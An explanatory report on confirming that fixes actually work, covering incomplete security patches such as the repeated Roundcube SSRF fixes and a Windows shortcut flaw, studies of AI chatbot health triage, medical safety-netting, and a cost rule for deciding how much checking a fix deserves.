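A good fix protects people only once it reaches the system they use, and only for as long as it stays there. The best public evidence about this stage comes from vulnerability management, the work of finding and removing known security flaws in an organisation's computers. Developers publish security fixes with dates and version numbers, and researchers and attackers study them closely, so failures that would go unnoticed elsewhere become public.

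### From a published patch to a removed vulnerability

A vulnerability is gone from a live system when the developer has issued a fix, someone has installed it, the system is running it, the fix closes every path to the flaw, and nothing has undone it since. Organisations usually track this work with tickets, which people can close at any of these points while the vulnerability is still there.

An "issued" fix may not be in the version customers use, because developers often repair the newest copy of their code first. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) interviews a researcher who looks for "backport gaps", security fixes that exist in a project's main code but are missing from a released version. Even after a project accepts a fix, the fix still has to go into a release. Trail of Bits keeps a public tally for an initiative covering 70 open-source projects.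 Of the 2,036 potential bugs the initiative had reported, some of which turned out not to need a fix, the projects had accepted fixes for 466 and had yet to decide on another 213 fixes.

Companies and volunteers who repackage software add their own delay. In March 2026 the developers of Roundcube, an open-source webmail program, released a fix for a flaw in how it handled links in emails. *CVE-2026-35540*, a status page from Debian, a version of Linux, still listed the packages for Debian's two newest stable releases as vulnerable after the fix had reached its development versions.

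Many available fixes also go uninstalled. Pixee's *One Fix in a Thousand* reports data from the cloud security company Orca on 104,390 alerts about AI software packages for which a patch existed. All but 106 of the alerts were still open. Orca sells tools that raise such alerts and Pixee sells automated repairs, so both benefit from an alarming number. The number may also exaggerate the neglect if Orca stops counting alerts once they are resolved.

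Installing an update doesn't change a program that is already running. A server can list the new version among its installed software and keep using the old one until someone restarts it. Some installed fixes also have to be turned on. Microsoft put a Windows security fix from February 2026 behind a feature flag, a setting that lets the company turn on a change for some computers before others. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) reports that Windows behaves as it did before the fix when the flag is off.

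Finally, a fix can disappear when someone restores a backup, rebuilds a server from an old template, or returns to the previous version because the update broke something. Vuorikoski's *CVE-2026-35537+more* (2026) notes that Roundcube's March release broke things, which the developers corrected 11 days later. An administrator who returned to the old version in the meantime would also have removed the security fix. Fixes can also disappear from the official product. Pixee's *Weekly Security Briefings* (2026) describes a Windows bug that Microsoft patched in 2020. In May 2026, the original proof of concept, unchanged, again gave full control of an up-to-date Windows 11 computer, which suggests that a later change to Windows had undone the fix.

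### What a version check, a rescan and a repeated attack show

People usually confirm a security fix by checking the version number, rerunning a vulnerability scanner, or repeating the attack.

| | Version check | Scanner rescan | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the fixed version installed? | Yes, if the number is reliable | Usually | Not directly |
| Is the fix running? | No | Only if the scanner probes the running system | Yes, for the attack tried |
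| Does the fix close every path? | No | No | Only the paths tried |

A version check can produce both false alarms and false assurance. Roundcube released its fix in version 1.6.14, but Debian copied the fix into a package still numbered 1.6.5, changing only the suffix (Debian, 2026). A tool that compared 1.6.5 with 1.6.14 would wrongly report the repaired package as vulnerable. Version 1.6.14 itself passed the comparison for more than two months before its fix proved incomplete.

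Many scanners find a flaw by reading the software's version number, so a clean rescan shows only that the number has changed. Others send a harmless request to the running program and check how it responds. That is better evidence, but the request usually tests only the known form of the attack. The person closing the ticket should find out which test the scanner ran before treating a clean scan as confirmation.

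Repeating the attack tests the running system, so it can reveal a missed restart or an inactive setting. But the attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as a firewall that blocks the tester's computer. The tester should therefore first confirm that the attack works on an unpatched copy set up in the same way. What the tester watches for also matters, as a Windows vulnerability showed in 2026.

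### CVE-2026-21510: the attack failed but the leak continued

In December 2025 the hacking group APT28 (Fancy Bear) attacked targets in Ukraine and several EU countries with malicious Windows shortcut files. One of the vulnerabilities it used, CVE-2026-21510, let a shortcut load code from the attacker's server as if the code were part of the Windows Control Panel, and Windows skipped SmartScreen, its check on untrusted files. Microsoft's February fix added the check just before the code would run.

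Dahan's team at the internet company Akamai tested the fix and found that SmartScreen now blocked the code, but the computer still contacted the attacker's server. When a user opened the folder containing the shortcut, even without clicking on the shortcut, Windows tried to fetch its icon before the new check ran. Windows then automatically tried to log in to the server, sending data derived from the user's password that the attacker could try to crack or reuse.

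A tester who repeated the attack and watched only for malicious code would have judged the February fix a success and missed the leak visible in the network traffic. Microsoft fixed the leak on April 14 as CVE-2026-32202. Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026) reports that Microsoft did not confirm attackers were using the flaw until about two weeks later, so security teams had no official reason to hurry before then.

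*Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the second notice also didn't mention the first vulnerability. An organisation that had closed its ticket for CVE-2026-21510 in February would have had no prompt to reopen it.

### Roundcube: four fixes in five months

HTML emails can link to a stylesheet, a file that controls fonts and colours, and Roundcube's server would fetch that file for the reader. An attacker could send an email with a link to a machine on the organisation's private network, and the server would send a request there. This attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), can expose information on machines that outsiders can't reach. The researcher Georgios Tsimpidas reported the flaw, according to the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

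Roundcube released its first fix in version 1.6.14 on March 18, 2026, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-35540*. The fix blocked links to private addresses, including 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. But *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, explains that the fix let through 127.1 and 0x7f000001, which are other ways to write 127.0.0.1, and domain names that lead to the same address.

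The second fix came on May 24. *CVE-2026-48843* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the new vulnerability to an insufficient fix for the first one. By then, anyone who had installed the March release on its first day and closed the ticket had wrongly considered the problem fixed for 67 days.

The third fix, on July 5, was also incomplete. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62643* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to insufficient fixes for both earlier ones. The fourth fix, on August 9, extended the check to two more ranges of local addresses. According to Roundcube's *Security updates 1.6.18 and 1.7.3 released* (2026), it also dealt with names from nip.io and sslip.io that had evaded the check. These services provide names that contain an address, so 127.0.0.1.nip.io leads to 127.0.0.1. The official record for this last vulnerability, reproduced in Lutra Security's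 *CVE-2026-75006* (2026), lists all three earlier fixes as insufficient.

Each fix extended a list of forbidden destinations, and this kind of repair often blocks only the reported input. A sturdier design would look up the numerical address behind every name and check that address before the server contacted it. This would have caught the alternative spellings and the nip.io names, though the developers would still have needed a complete list of private address ranges. An administrator could also have limited the damage through all four releases by using a firewall to stop the mail server from contacting internal machines it had no need to reach.

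A ticket from the Linux distribution Fedora shows how ordinary the resulting false assurance is. Grant (2026) opened it for the third vulnerability on July 14, and it was closed on July 16, with the new Roundcube packages recorded as the fix. Fedora had followed normal practice by closing the ticket once it had packaged the developer's fix. Just over three weeks later, Roundcube released another fix because that one was insufficient. The ticket's description already listed two failed fixes for the same flaw, which was a good reason to test the third fix before closing the ticket.

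Tracking by CVE number makes such mistakes harder to notice. Each failed Roundcube fix led to a new number, so the old tickets stayed closed and still looked correct. Openwall points out that Roundcube's announcements don't include CVE numbers. Administrators therefore had to match the releases to the records themselves. A search for everything recently published about Roundcube's handling of stylesheets would have shown that the fixes kept failing.

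### How often released fixes prove incomplete

Published failure rates for security patches leave out failures nobody noticed, as do the older figures for human bug fixes. Li and Paxson (2018), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software. They estimated that about 7% of security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely and about 5% caused new problems.

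Qi, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* that Li and Paxson analysed only 100 cases with several patches. Qi, Li and Wang collected 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches from the US National Vulnerability Database and read all 1,646 that had more than one patch.

When a vulnerability had several patches, the reason was often harmless. In 830 cases, developers were repairing different versions of a program, or different programs with the same flaw. But in 641 cases an earlier fix was incomplete, and in 119 an earlier fix had introduced a new bug. The incomplete fixes amount to about 2.6% of all vulnerabilities with patches.

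One of them was in the Linux kernel. A program read a number from a disk and reserved memory to match, so the first patch rejected any number above a maximum. But the program could treat a very large number as negative, which put it below the maximum. A second patch corrected this eighteen days later.

The 2.6% is lower than Li and Paxson's estimate, probably in part because of how Qi and colleagues collected their cases. They could identify a failed fix only if the database listed the later patch under the same CVE number. They would have counted the Roundcube flaw as four vulnerabilities and might not have recorded an incomplete fix for any of them. At the high end, Netlas' *When Patches Fail* (2025) cites research in which 15.5% of security patches needed a later fix. However, Netlas sells internet scanning data, and a later fix doesn't always mean that the original vulnerability remained.

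Qi and colleagues also tested whether software could detect an incomplete fix from the code. They ran seven vulnerability detection models on code from before and after the final patch. None was right even half the time, whereas labelling every sample vulnerable would have scored 57%. The models often classified the original, partly fixed and fully fixed code the same way because the differences were so small. A tool that searched for copies of a repaired flaw elsewhere found about half of them. The researchers left out large language models, which might have been trained on the answers, so these results don't show how well current AI reviewers would do.

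In 2020, researchers detected attackers using 24 vulnerabilities that the software makers had not known about. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, found that six of the 24 (25%) were closely related to vulnerabilities that were already public, and thought better investigation and patching might have prevented them. The six cases show that attackers exploit incomplete fixes, but the 25% is a share of exploited vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how often fixes are incomplete.

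### The jump in 2026

In October 2026, the company Terra Security published an analysis, "How security patches became maps for attackers". Its researcher Oren Yomtov searched every published CVE record and every security notice reviewed by the code-hosting site GitHub for later notices that described an earlier fix as incomplete or open to bypass. He found that the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported broken rose about eightfold in 2026.

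According to Antipov, about 0.2% of the fixes from 2019 to 2025 drew a report of this kind within 90 days, compared with 2.3% in 2026, an increase of roughly 11 times. Rounding can't fully explain why Terra's multiple is only eight, because even a starting rate of 0.25% would give about nine. Terra may have used a different period or method, but the increase is large on either calculation.

The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Markovic, fixes for these were reported as incomplete or open to bypass roughly four times as often as the same vendors' other fixes. Comparing bugs from the same vendors helps rule out the possibility that attackers prefer careless vendors. Yomtov thinks the likely reason is that more people study the fix for an exploited bug and find what it missed. These bugs may also be harder to fix, or developers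 may fix them more hastily.

SSRF's share of the broken fixes was 4.6 times its share of all CVEs. For prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes properties common to many objects in a JavaScript program, the ratio was 11. Developers often fix both types of vulnerability by blocking a list of known bad inputs.

Terra also found that 3.2% of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel arose in code that developers had added to fix another vulnerability. In two parts of the kernel that change often, the share was about 10%. This is a share of vulnerabilities, not of patches, so Antipov rightly warns against concluding that one patch in ten failed.

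#### More scrutiny, more reporting or worse fixes

A rise in reported failures could mean fixes got worse or people got better at finding flaws in them. Suppose 10% of fixes are incomplete every year. If outsiders used to find 2% of those within 90 days and found 23% in 2026, the reported rate would rise from 0.2% to 2.3% without any change in the quality of the fixes.

There is good evidence that scrutiny of patches has increased. AI tools make it much quicker to compare a program before and after a patch. In September, specialists used AI to analyse a patch for MikroTik's network equipment in an hour. In August, a bypass for a fix in the printing software PaperCut appeared within a day. Akamai used an AI tool to study Microsoft's February update. Individual researchers also benefit from reading old patches. In *Every CVE Unlocks Another One*, shmulc describes finding two new vulnerabilities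 in the download manager pyLoad by reading about ten earlier ones.

Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week* reports that private vulnerability reports on GitHub also rose, from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week by May. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed notices in May, five times its usual monthly number. They had earlier fallen to a four-year low, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. The increase in reports could raise the share of fixes that fail if reports about failed fixes grew faster than the rest, or if GitHub became more likely to review them, but it doesn't raise that share by itself.

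AI-written fixes are also a plausible cause, given how often such patches failed in experiments. Mierczuk and colleagues note that these fixes are already entering software everywhere, with unknown long-term effects. Kobie (2026) observes in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* that the jump came in the spring, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI announced models specialised in security, though Terra did not directly blame AI. Increased scrutiny would fit the timing equally well, because the same models find flaws in fixes. The published rates also don't separate AI-written fixes from human ones. Even if AI wrote none of the fixes, the large number of reports could have left developers with less time for each one.

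In a fairer test, the same reviewers would check a random sample of fixes from 2024 and 2026 without knowing the year. Until someone does this, increased scrutiny seems the best-supported explanation for at least part of the jump. That explanation implies that many fixes from before 2026 were also incomplete and that nobody had looked hard enough to notice. The 0.2% would then be a poor measure of how many tickets from those years were closed correctly.

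Terra sells security testing, so it has an interest in showing that patches can't be trusted. Even so, the failure rates it reports are far below those from experiments on AI patches, which graded drafts that no one had reviewed.

### How often organisations retest

There appears to be no official or academic estimate of how many organisations repeat an attack after marking a vulnerability as fixed, or of how often the attack still works. Some industries do require retesting. For example, under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, organisations must repeat penetration testing, in which testers imitate attackers, to verify that they have corrected the weaknesses found in the first test.

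The closest evidence on how often fixes fail when retested comes from a very small, self-published case study by Exploit Intel. The company ran automated attacks on patched software for five vulnerabilities in Java programs and found that three of the fixes were incomplete or could be bypassed. In one case, the version described as fixed was still exploitable. Five cases are too few to establish a general rate, and the case study promotes the kind of automated testing it used.

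An organisation can measure its own rate of wrongly closed tickets by retesting a random sample of them. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even if 60 tickets all pass, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. It also helps to record where each failure happened, because small failure rates at each step add up. If each of the five conditions for removing a vulnerability holds for 97% of tickets, independently of the others, about 14% of closed tickets will be wrong. If most of those failures were missed restarts, dealing with them would take much less work than repeating every attack.

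### Closing a ticket

The person who applied the fix should be able to mark it as installed, but someone else should close the ticket. For a serious vulnerability, this could be a security analyst who can repeat the attack. For a routine update, a colleague who reads the evidence may be enough. An AI agent that proposed or installed the fix should not close the ticket either. If it reports that it restarted the server, a reviewer can easily check that against the server's record of when the program last started.

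That person needs to see four things:

1. The installed version includes the fix according to whoever supplied the package, which for a Debian package means Debian's records and not only the original developer's version number.
2. The program started after the installation, and any setting that activates the fix is on.
3. The original attack works on an unpatched copy and fails on the live system or an exact copy of it.
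4. A few variants fail too, and the tester has looked for other effects, such as unexpected network connections.

Most organisations can't do all of this for every update. When they skip the last two checks, they should mark the ticket with a status such as "patched, not confirmed", so that nobody later mistakes the patch for a tested repair. Given Terra's finding about exploited vulnerabilities, those should be tested first. Any simple second safeguard should stay in place after the patch. Help Net Security recommends blocking outgoing traffic of the type used in the Windows leak, where possible, which would have helped even while the February fix was incomplete.

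The ticket also needs a date for rechecking the fix, and 30 days can be too soon. In the Dallas study, where the researchers could time the follow-up to an incomplete fix, about 93% of the final patches came within 30 days of the first. But the study tends to miss slow failures, which often receive a new CVE number. Roundcube's intervals were 67, 42 and 35 days, so a check 30 days after each release would have come too early every time, but a second check at 90 days would have caught all three failures.

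At each check, someone should search for new notices about the product and the affected feature, as well as the original CVE number, and confirm that the fix is still installed and running. They should also repeat the test after a major update, a restored backup or a rebuilt server. If a new notice describes the earlier fix as incomplete, they should reopen the old ticket and link it to the new one, so that the next person can see that an earlier fix didn't fully remove the flaw.

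## Checking advice whose result cannot be tested at once

Repeating a failing case is a way to check advice only if someone can make the failure happen again. A person whose headache has passed can't bring it back on demand to test an AI's explanation. A tenant in a dispute may get only one attempt at a claim, and a mistake on a tax return can go unnoticed for years.

Economists call a service a "credence good" if its buyers can't easily judge its quality. Medicine, car repair and financial advice are standard examples. People increasingly use AI in these areas. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts. Most studies of what happens after people take AI advice in these areas concern health.

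### Why feeling better proves little

Many symptoms ease whatever the patient does. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* points out that an illness that comes and goes gives people many chances to credit a treatment that did nothing. Because people tend to ask for help when a problem is at its worst, their symptoms will probably be closer to the usual level the next time anyone measures them, an effect called regression to the mean.

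In *Not just spontaneous remission* (2026), Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues simulated patients whose symptoms vary around a personal average. If a patient's symptoms start at a distance *d* above that average, the expected distance after *t* days is

*d* × *r*ᵗ,

where *r* is the stability of symptoms from one day to the next. With *r* at 0.98, about 87% of the excess remains after a week and 55% after 30 days. Any advice the patient received on the first day would seem to have helped.

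Real patients fitted this model only partly. Huhn and colleagues studied 8,744 people who had referred themselves to a Swedish online clinic for depression, anxiety disorders or insomnia. On average, their symptoms improved before treatment began, but people who waited longer improved only slightly more, so gradual recovery can't explain most of the change. Other possible reasons include measurement error, relief at having asked for help, and a tendency to report worse symptoms when applying for treatment. If the same applies to people who consult an AI, feeling better the next morning is weak evidence too.

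The conversation itself can also improve someone's mood. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which people felt more positive after talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than after talking to one that avoided it. The benefit shrank with repeated conversations, which did not improve people's longer-term wellbeing.

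Symptoms can ease even when their cause remains. Suppose 100 people follow an AI's advice for a recurring complaint, and it removes the cause for 50 of them. Within a week, symptoms ease for 45 of those 50 and for 35 of the other 50, whose complaint will return. If everyone who feels better considers the problem solved, 35 of 80 are wrong, a false assurance rate of 44%. Of the 20 people who don't feel better, 15 still have the underlying problem, so in this invented example a lack of improvement is stronger evidence that the advice failed than improvement is that it worked.

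Hospital records can be ambiguous in the same way, because a patient who doesn't return may have recovered or may have wrongly stopped worrying. In an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits to a large public hospital in China, Chen and colleagues randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Patients offered it were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. The result was only marginally significant, and Chen and colleagues caution that it may reflect a change in when people seek care rather than better health.

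*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his 60s who had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure. The specialist who had treated him called the symptoms harmless but told him to see a doctor or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, the man asked ChatGPT whether the procedure could cause visual disturbances. He was already considering a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. ChatGPT told him to inform his doctor but also said that such disturbances were possible and usually temporary, and he stayed at home.

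About 24 hours later, after a third episode, he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain that can precede a stroke. He recovered fully. Each episode had ended by itself, which made the reassuring explanation easier to believe. The paper's title blames only ChatGPT, but the specialist had reassured him first, and he ignored the instruction to return. He used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old.

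### Using a chatbot to decide where to seek care

*CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider. Many people also act on what they read. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it.

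The best test of whether such conversations help is a randomised trial led from Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home, described in a written scenario. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search. Both groups then chose a response and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

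| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was significantly better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition and about as good at choosing a response. On their own, the models did very well only at naming conditions. They chose the wrong response in more than 40% of cases, so even a user who made no mistakes and followed their advice would often have gone to the wrong place.

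In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were poor at identifying the correct ones.

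Small differences in wording could change the advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two participants who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care. The other mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested "a migraine or tension headache" and advised rest in a dark room.

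Participants in every group of the trial tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The differences between the groups were not significant, so the trial does not show that chatbots made people more complacent than a web search would have. Participants were also acting out a scenario, without the fear or pain that might have led them to see a doctor.

The models date from 2024. One of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. But the main 2026 tests of whether AI recognises urgent problems used written cases without human users, so they can't show whether people now use the answers better.

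### When AI says an urgent problem can wait

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to assign each version one of four levels of urgency.

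The 52% is 33 of 64 answers about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In all 33, 28 of them about asthma, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In one asthma case, it identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis.

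A critic quoted by Advisory Board (2026) warned of a "false sense of security". OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use, because people can ask follow-up questions and give more context.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered by giving the original cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the same four emergency cases, the share of answers rated as not urgent enough depended heavily on how the models had to reply.

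| Question and answer format | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original wording, choice of four levels | 17% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's wording, choice of four levels | 21% |

The 50% is weaker support for the original result than it appears, because the free answers generally advised the patient to get care the same day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. The scoring had no level for this, so the AI judges put it under "24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe. The asthma case without test results scored badly in every format, but the same doctor did not agree that it clearly required the emergency department.

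So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often AI tells people with emergencies to wait. The two teams disagree about whether real use would raise or lower it. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice, as they did in the Oxford trial. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask for missing details, which neither study allowed. They call for a test in which the chatbot's questions get scripted answers.

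Getting the same answer twice doesn't show that it is correct either. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested a commercial model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms, with settings that made its answers more repeatable. The model still underestimated urgent warning signs.

AI can also err towards caution. ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, usually by suggesting a routine appointment. When the chatbot in the Chinese experiment discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservations 94.5% of the time. Some tools seem to improve decisions. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare.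 Unusually, the study looked at the care people received as well as their intentions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that experiments on whether people follow such advice had relied largely on intentions.

### Reassurance after a medical all-clear

Research on medical tests suggests how long reassurance can last. *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* describes interviews with patients whose doctors had investigated such symptoms and found no cancer. Many said a false sense of security had led them to delay seeking help when warning signs appeared months or even years later. Some had not known what to do if symptoms returned, and many worried about seeming like hypochondriacs.

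Screening, which tests people who have no symptoms, may have a weaker effect. *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result* reports on focus groups with people whose stool samples had shown no hidden blood. Some were surprised to learn that this did not rule out cancer. Participants recognised that reassurance could lead someone to delay seeking help, but overall they did not think it would stop them from seeing a doctor about persistent symptoms.

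The focus groups predicted their own behaviour and the interviewed patients explained past delays, so both accounts could be wrong. Neither study measured how much delay the reassurance caused. People who ask an AI about a symptom are probably more like the interviewed patients, because they already have something to explain away. Their reassurance also has a weaker basis, because a stool test examines a sample, whereas a chatbot often has only the person's description.

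### Five questions about a Mac

People with home computer problems usually find out sooner whether advice worked, but only if they know what to look for. In December 2025, Howard Oakley, who writes about Macs, asked Google's AI five questions with known catches and published the results in The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac*. Three of the answers show different ways advice can fail.

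Oakley asked how to reset a home folder's permissions, which control who can open its files. The AI told him to restart the Mac in recovery mode, open the password reset tool and press the "Reset Home Directory Permissions and ACLs" button. The tool has no such button and has nothing to do with permissions. The AI had linked to support material from 2011. This failure is easy to notice, because the user can't complete the steps.

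He also asked how to run an unsigned app, one without the digital signature that macOS uses to check software. The AI's last suggestion was a command that turns off two of the Mac's security checks. Even with these checks off, Macs with Apple's own processors will not run unsigned code. The owner would see that the app was still blocked, but might give up without turning the checks back on, leaving a latent condition.

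The answer most likely to cause false assurance was about reducing "System Data", a storage category that can grow very large. The AI suggested some relevant steps, but it also suggested removing unused apps and files, which are not part of that category. Anyone who removed them would gain free space and might think the problem was solved, even though System Data stayed the same size.

Oakley chose the questions to expose weaknesses, and Google's AI can answer the same question differently each time, so the test doesn't measure how often the AI fails. It still suggests two quick checks. Before following the steps, the user can check whether the menus and buttons exist. Afterwards, the user should check the number that prompted the question, in this case the size of System Data rather than the total free space.

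### A written expectation instead of a test

Family doctors face this problem daily because most of their consultations end without a definite diagnosis. They often wait to see how symptoms develop, a technique called the "test of time". *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, a research review, warns that waiting can harm patients unless doctors combine it with "safety-netting".

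The British doctor Roger Neighbour introduced the term "safety-netting" in 1987. He suggested that doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. Doctors now share the answers with patients. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* (Edwards, Ridd and colleagues, 2019) defines safety-netting advice as information that helps patients recognise when to seek further help, for instance because their condition has changed or failed to improve.

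Someone following an AI's advice can write down the same three things before starting. These examples are invented.

| Advice | What should change, and by when | Sign that the advice has failed | Where to turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest, for a familiar type of headache | Pain gone by tomorrow | Sudden severe pain, or a stiff neck | Emergency care, immediately |
| Clear caches to shrink System Data | 20 GB smaller today, and still smaller in two weeks | Only other categories shrink, or it grows back | Apple support |
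| Write to a landlord about a deposit | Money or a written reply within 14 days | No reply by day 15 | A tenants' advice service |
| Ask the tax office to correct a deduction from wages | Correct amount within two paydays | Same deduction on the second payslip | The tax office or an accountant |

Setting a date matters because people can otherwise keep deciding to wait a little longer. The date should leave time to act, so the tenant needs to find out the deadline for a legal claim before choosing 14 days. Someone with a recurring complaint should compare their symptoms with a typical month, not with the day they asked for help, when the symptoms were probably at their worst.

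AI answers often contain part of such a plan. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate from a keyword search that 60% of the models' free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. The person still has to notice the condition and act on it, and participants in the Oxford trial often failed to use correct information from their conversations. It is safer to copy the warning signs onto paper and compare them with a health service's list, because an AI that has misjudged the illness may also give the wrong signs.

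The person can also ask about the explanation they fear most. Saenger and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave a more urgent answer when they asked directly whether the visual disturbances could be a stroke. One participant in the Oxford trial appeared to withhold some information and later use it to test the AI's suggestions. This is a clever way to check advice about a minor complaint, but it would be dangerous in an emergency.

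Some symptoms are too urgent to wait and see whether a chatbot's advice was right. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which reports on a study of ChatGPT Health, advises people with chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state to seek care directly. Patients should also follow a doctor's instruction to return if symptoms recur, whatever a chatbot says afterwards.

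### How well safety-netting works

Doctors widely regard safety-netting as good practice, but there is little direct evidence that it makes patients safer. *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* explains that a trial that withheld it from some patients might be considered unethical, because guidelines already recommend it. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on observing consultations. The cancer interviews provide indirect support, since patients gave the lack of advice about returning symptoms as a reason for not going back. The man with double vision is a counterexample, because he had clear advice and did not follow it.

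A written safety-netting plan can limit how long someone wrongly believes that advice worked, provided that the failure shows while there is still time to respond. It can't prove that the advice worked, because a headache that has gone by the next day might have gone anyway.

Some legal and financial advice fails without any such sign. If an AI gives the wrong instructions for witnessing a will, nobody may discover that the will is invalid until the person who made it has died, perhaps 30 years later. Setting a date to follow up would not help, so a lawyer needs to check the will when it is signed.

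## Deciding how much checking a fix deserves

It makes sense to pay a lawyer to check a will, since a mistake could lose the heirs their house, but there is no need to pay an expert to confirm that a printer works again, since the owner will find out the next time they print. Most AI-suggested fixes fall somewhere between these two cases.

### The decision rule

A check is worth doing if

*q* × *c* × *L* > *k*,

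where

- *q* is the chance that the fix has failed, given the checks it has already passed;
- *c* is the chance that this check would expose the failure;
- *L* is the extra cost if the failure goes unnoticed instead of coming to light now;
- *k* is the price of the check, including people's time.

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. *L* includes the damage done while people believe the problem is solved and any harm from dropping precautions. For the printer, *L* is close to zero.

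Factories use a similar rule for parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes the "all-or-none rule" of the quality expert W. Edwards Deming: under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every incoming part or none. Similarly, if every fix of some kind has the same *q*, *c*, *L* and *k*, the inequality gives the same result for all of them, and checking half makes sense only to measure the failure rate. But Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product, and that a product with a defective part will fail. A failed fix often gets no later test, so *L* can be much larger.

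*L* is usually the hardest term to estimate, so it can be easier to calculate the break-even value, *k* / (*q* × *c*), and ask whether the loss from an unnoticed failure would exceed it. Sorting fixes into rough classes also helps. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, suggests that a high-risk software change may need independent analysis tools, several kinds of tests, a review by the code's owner and a trial release to a few users, while a low-risk change to documentation needs far less.

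### A worked example with 100 patches

In Le and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.7, about 90 of every 100 patches stopped the crash and 61 were right, in the sense that they also passed the maintainers' tests. A patch that stops the crash therefore has a 61 in 90 chance of being right, or about 68%. If a second check passes every right patch and catches a share *c* of the 29 wrong ones, the chance that an accepted patch is right becomes

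61 / (61 + 29 × (1 − *c*)).

| Wrong patches the second check catches | Wrong patches left | Accepted patches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No second check | 29 | 68% |
| 20% | 23 | 72% |
| 40% | 17 | 78% |
| 55% | 13 | 82% |
| 70% | 9 | 88% |

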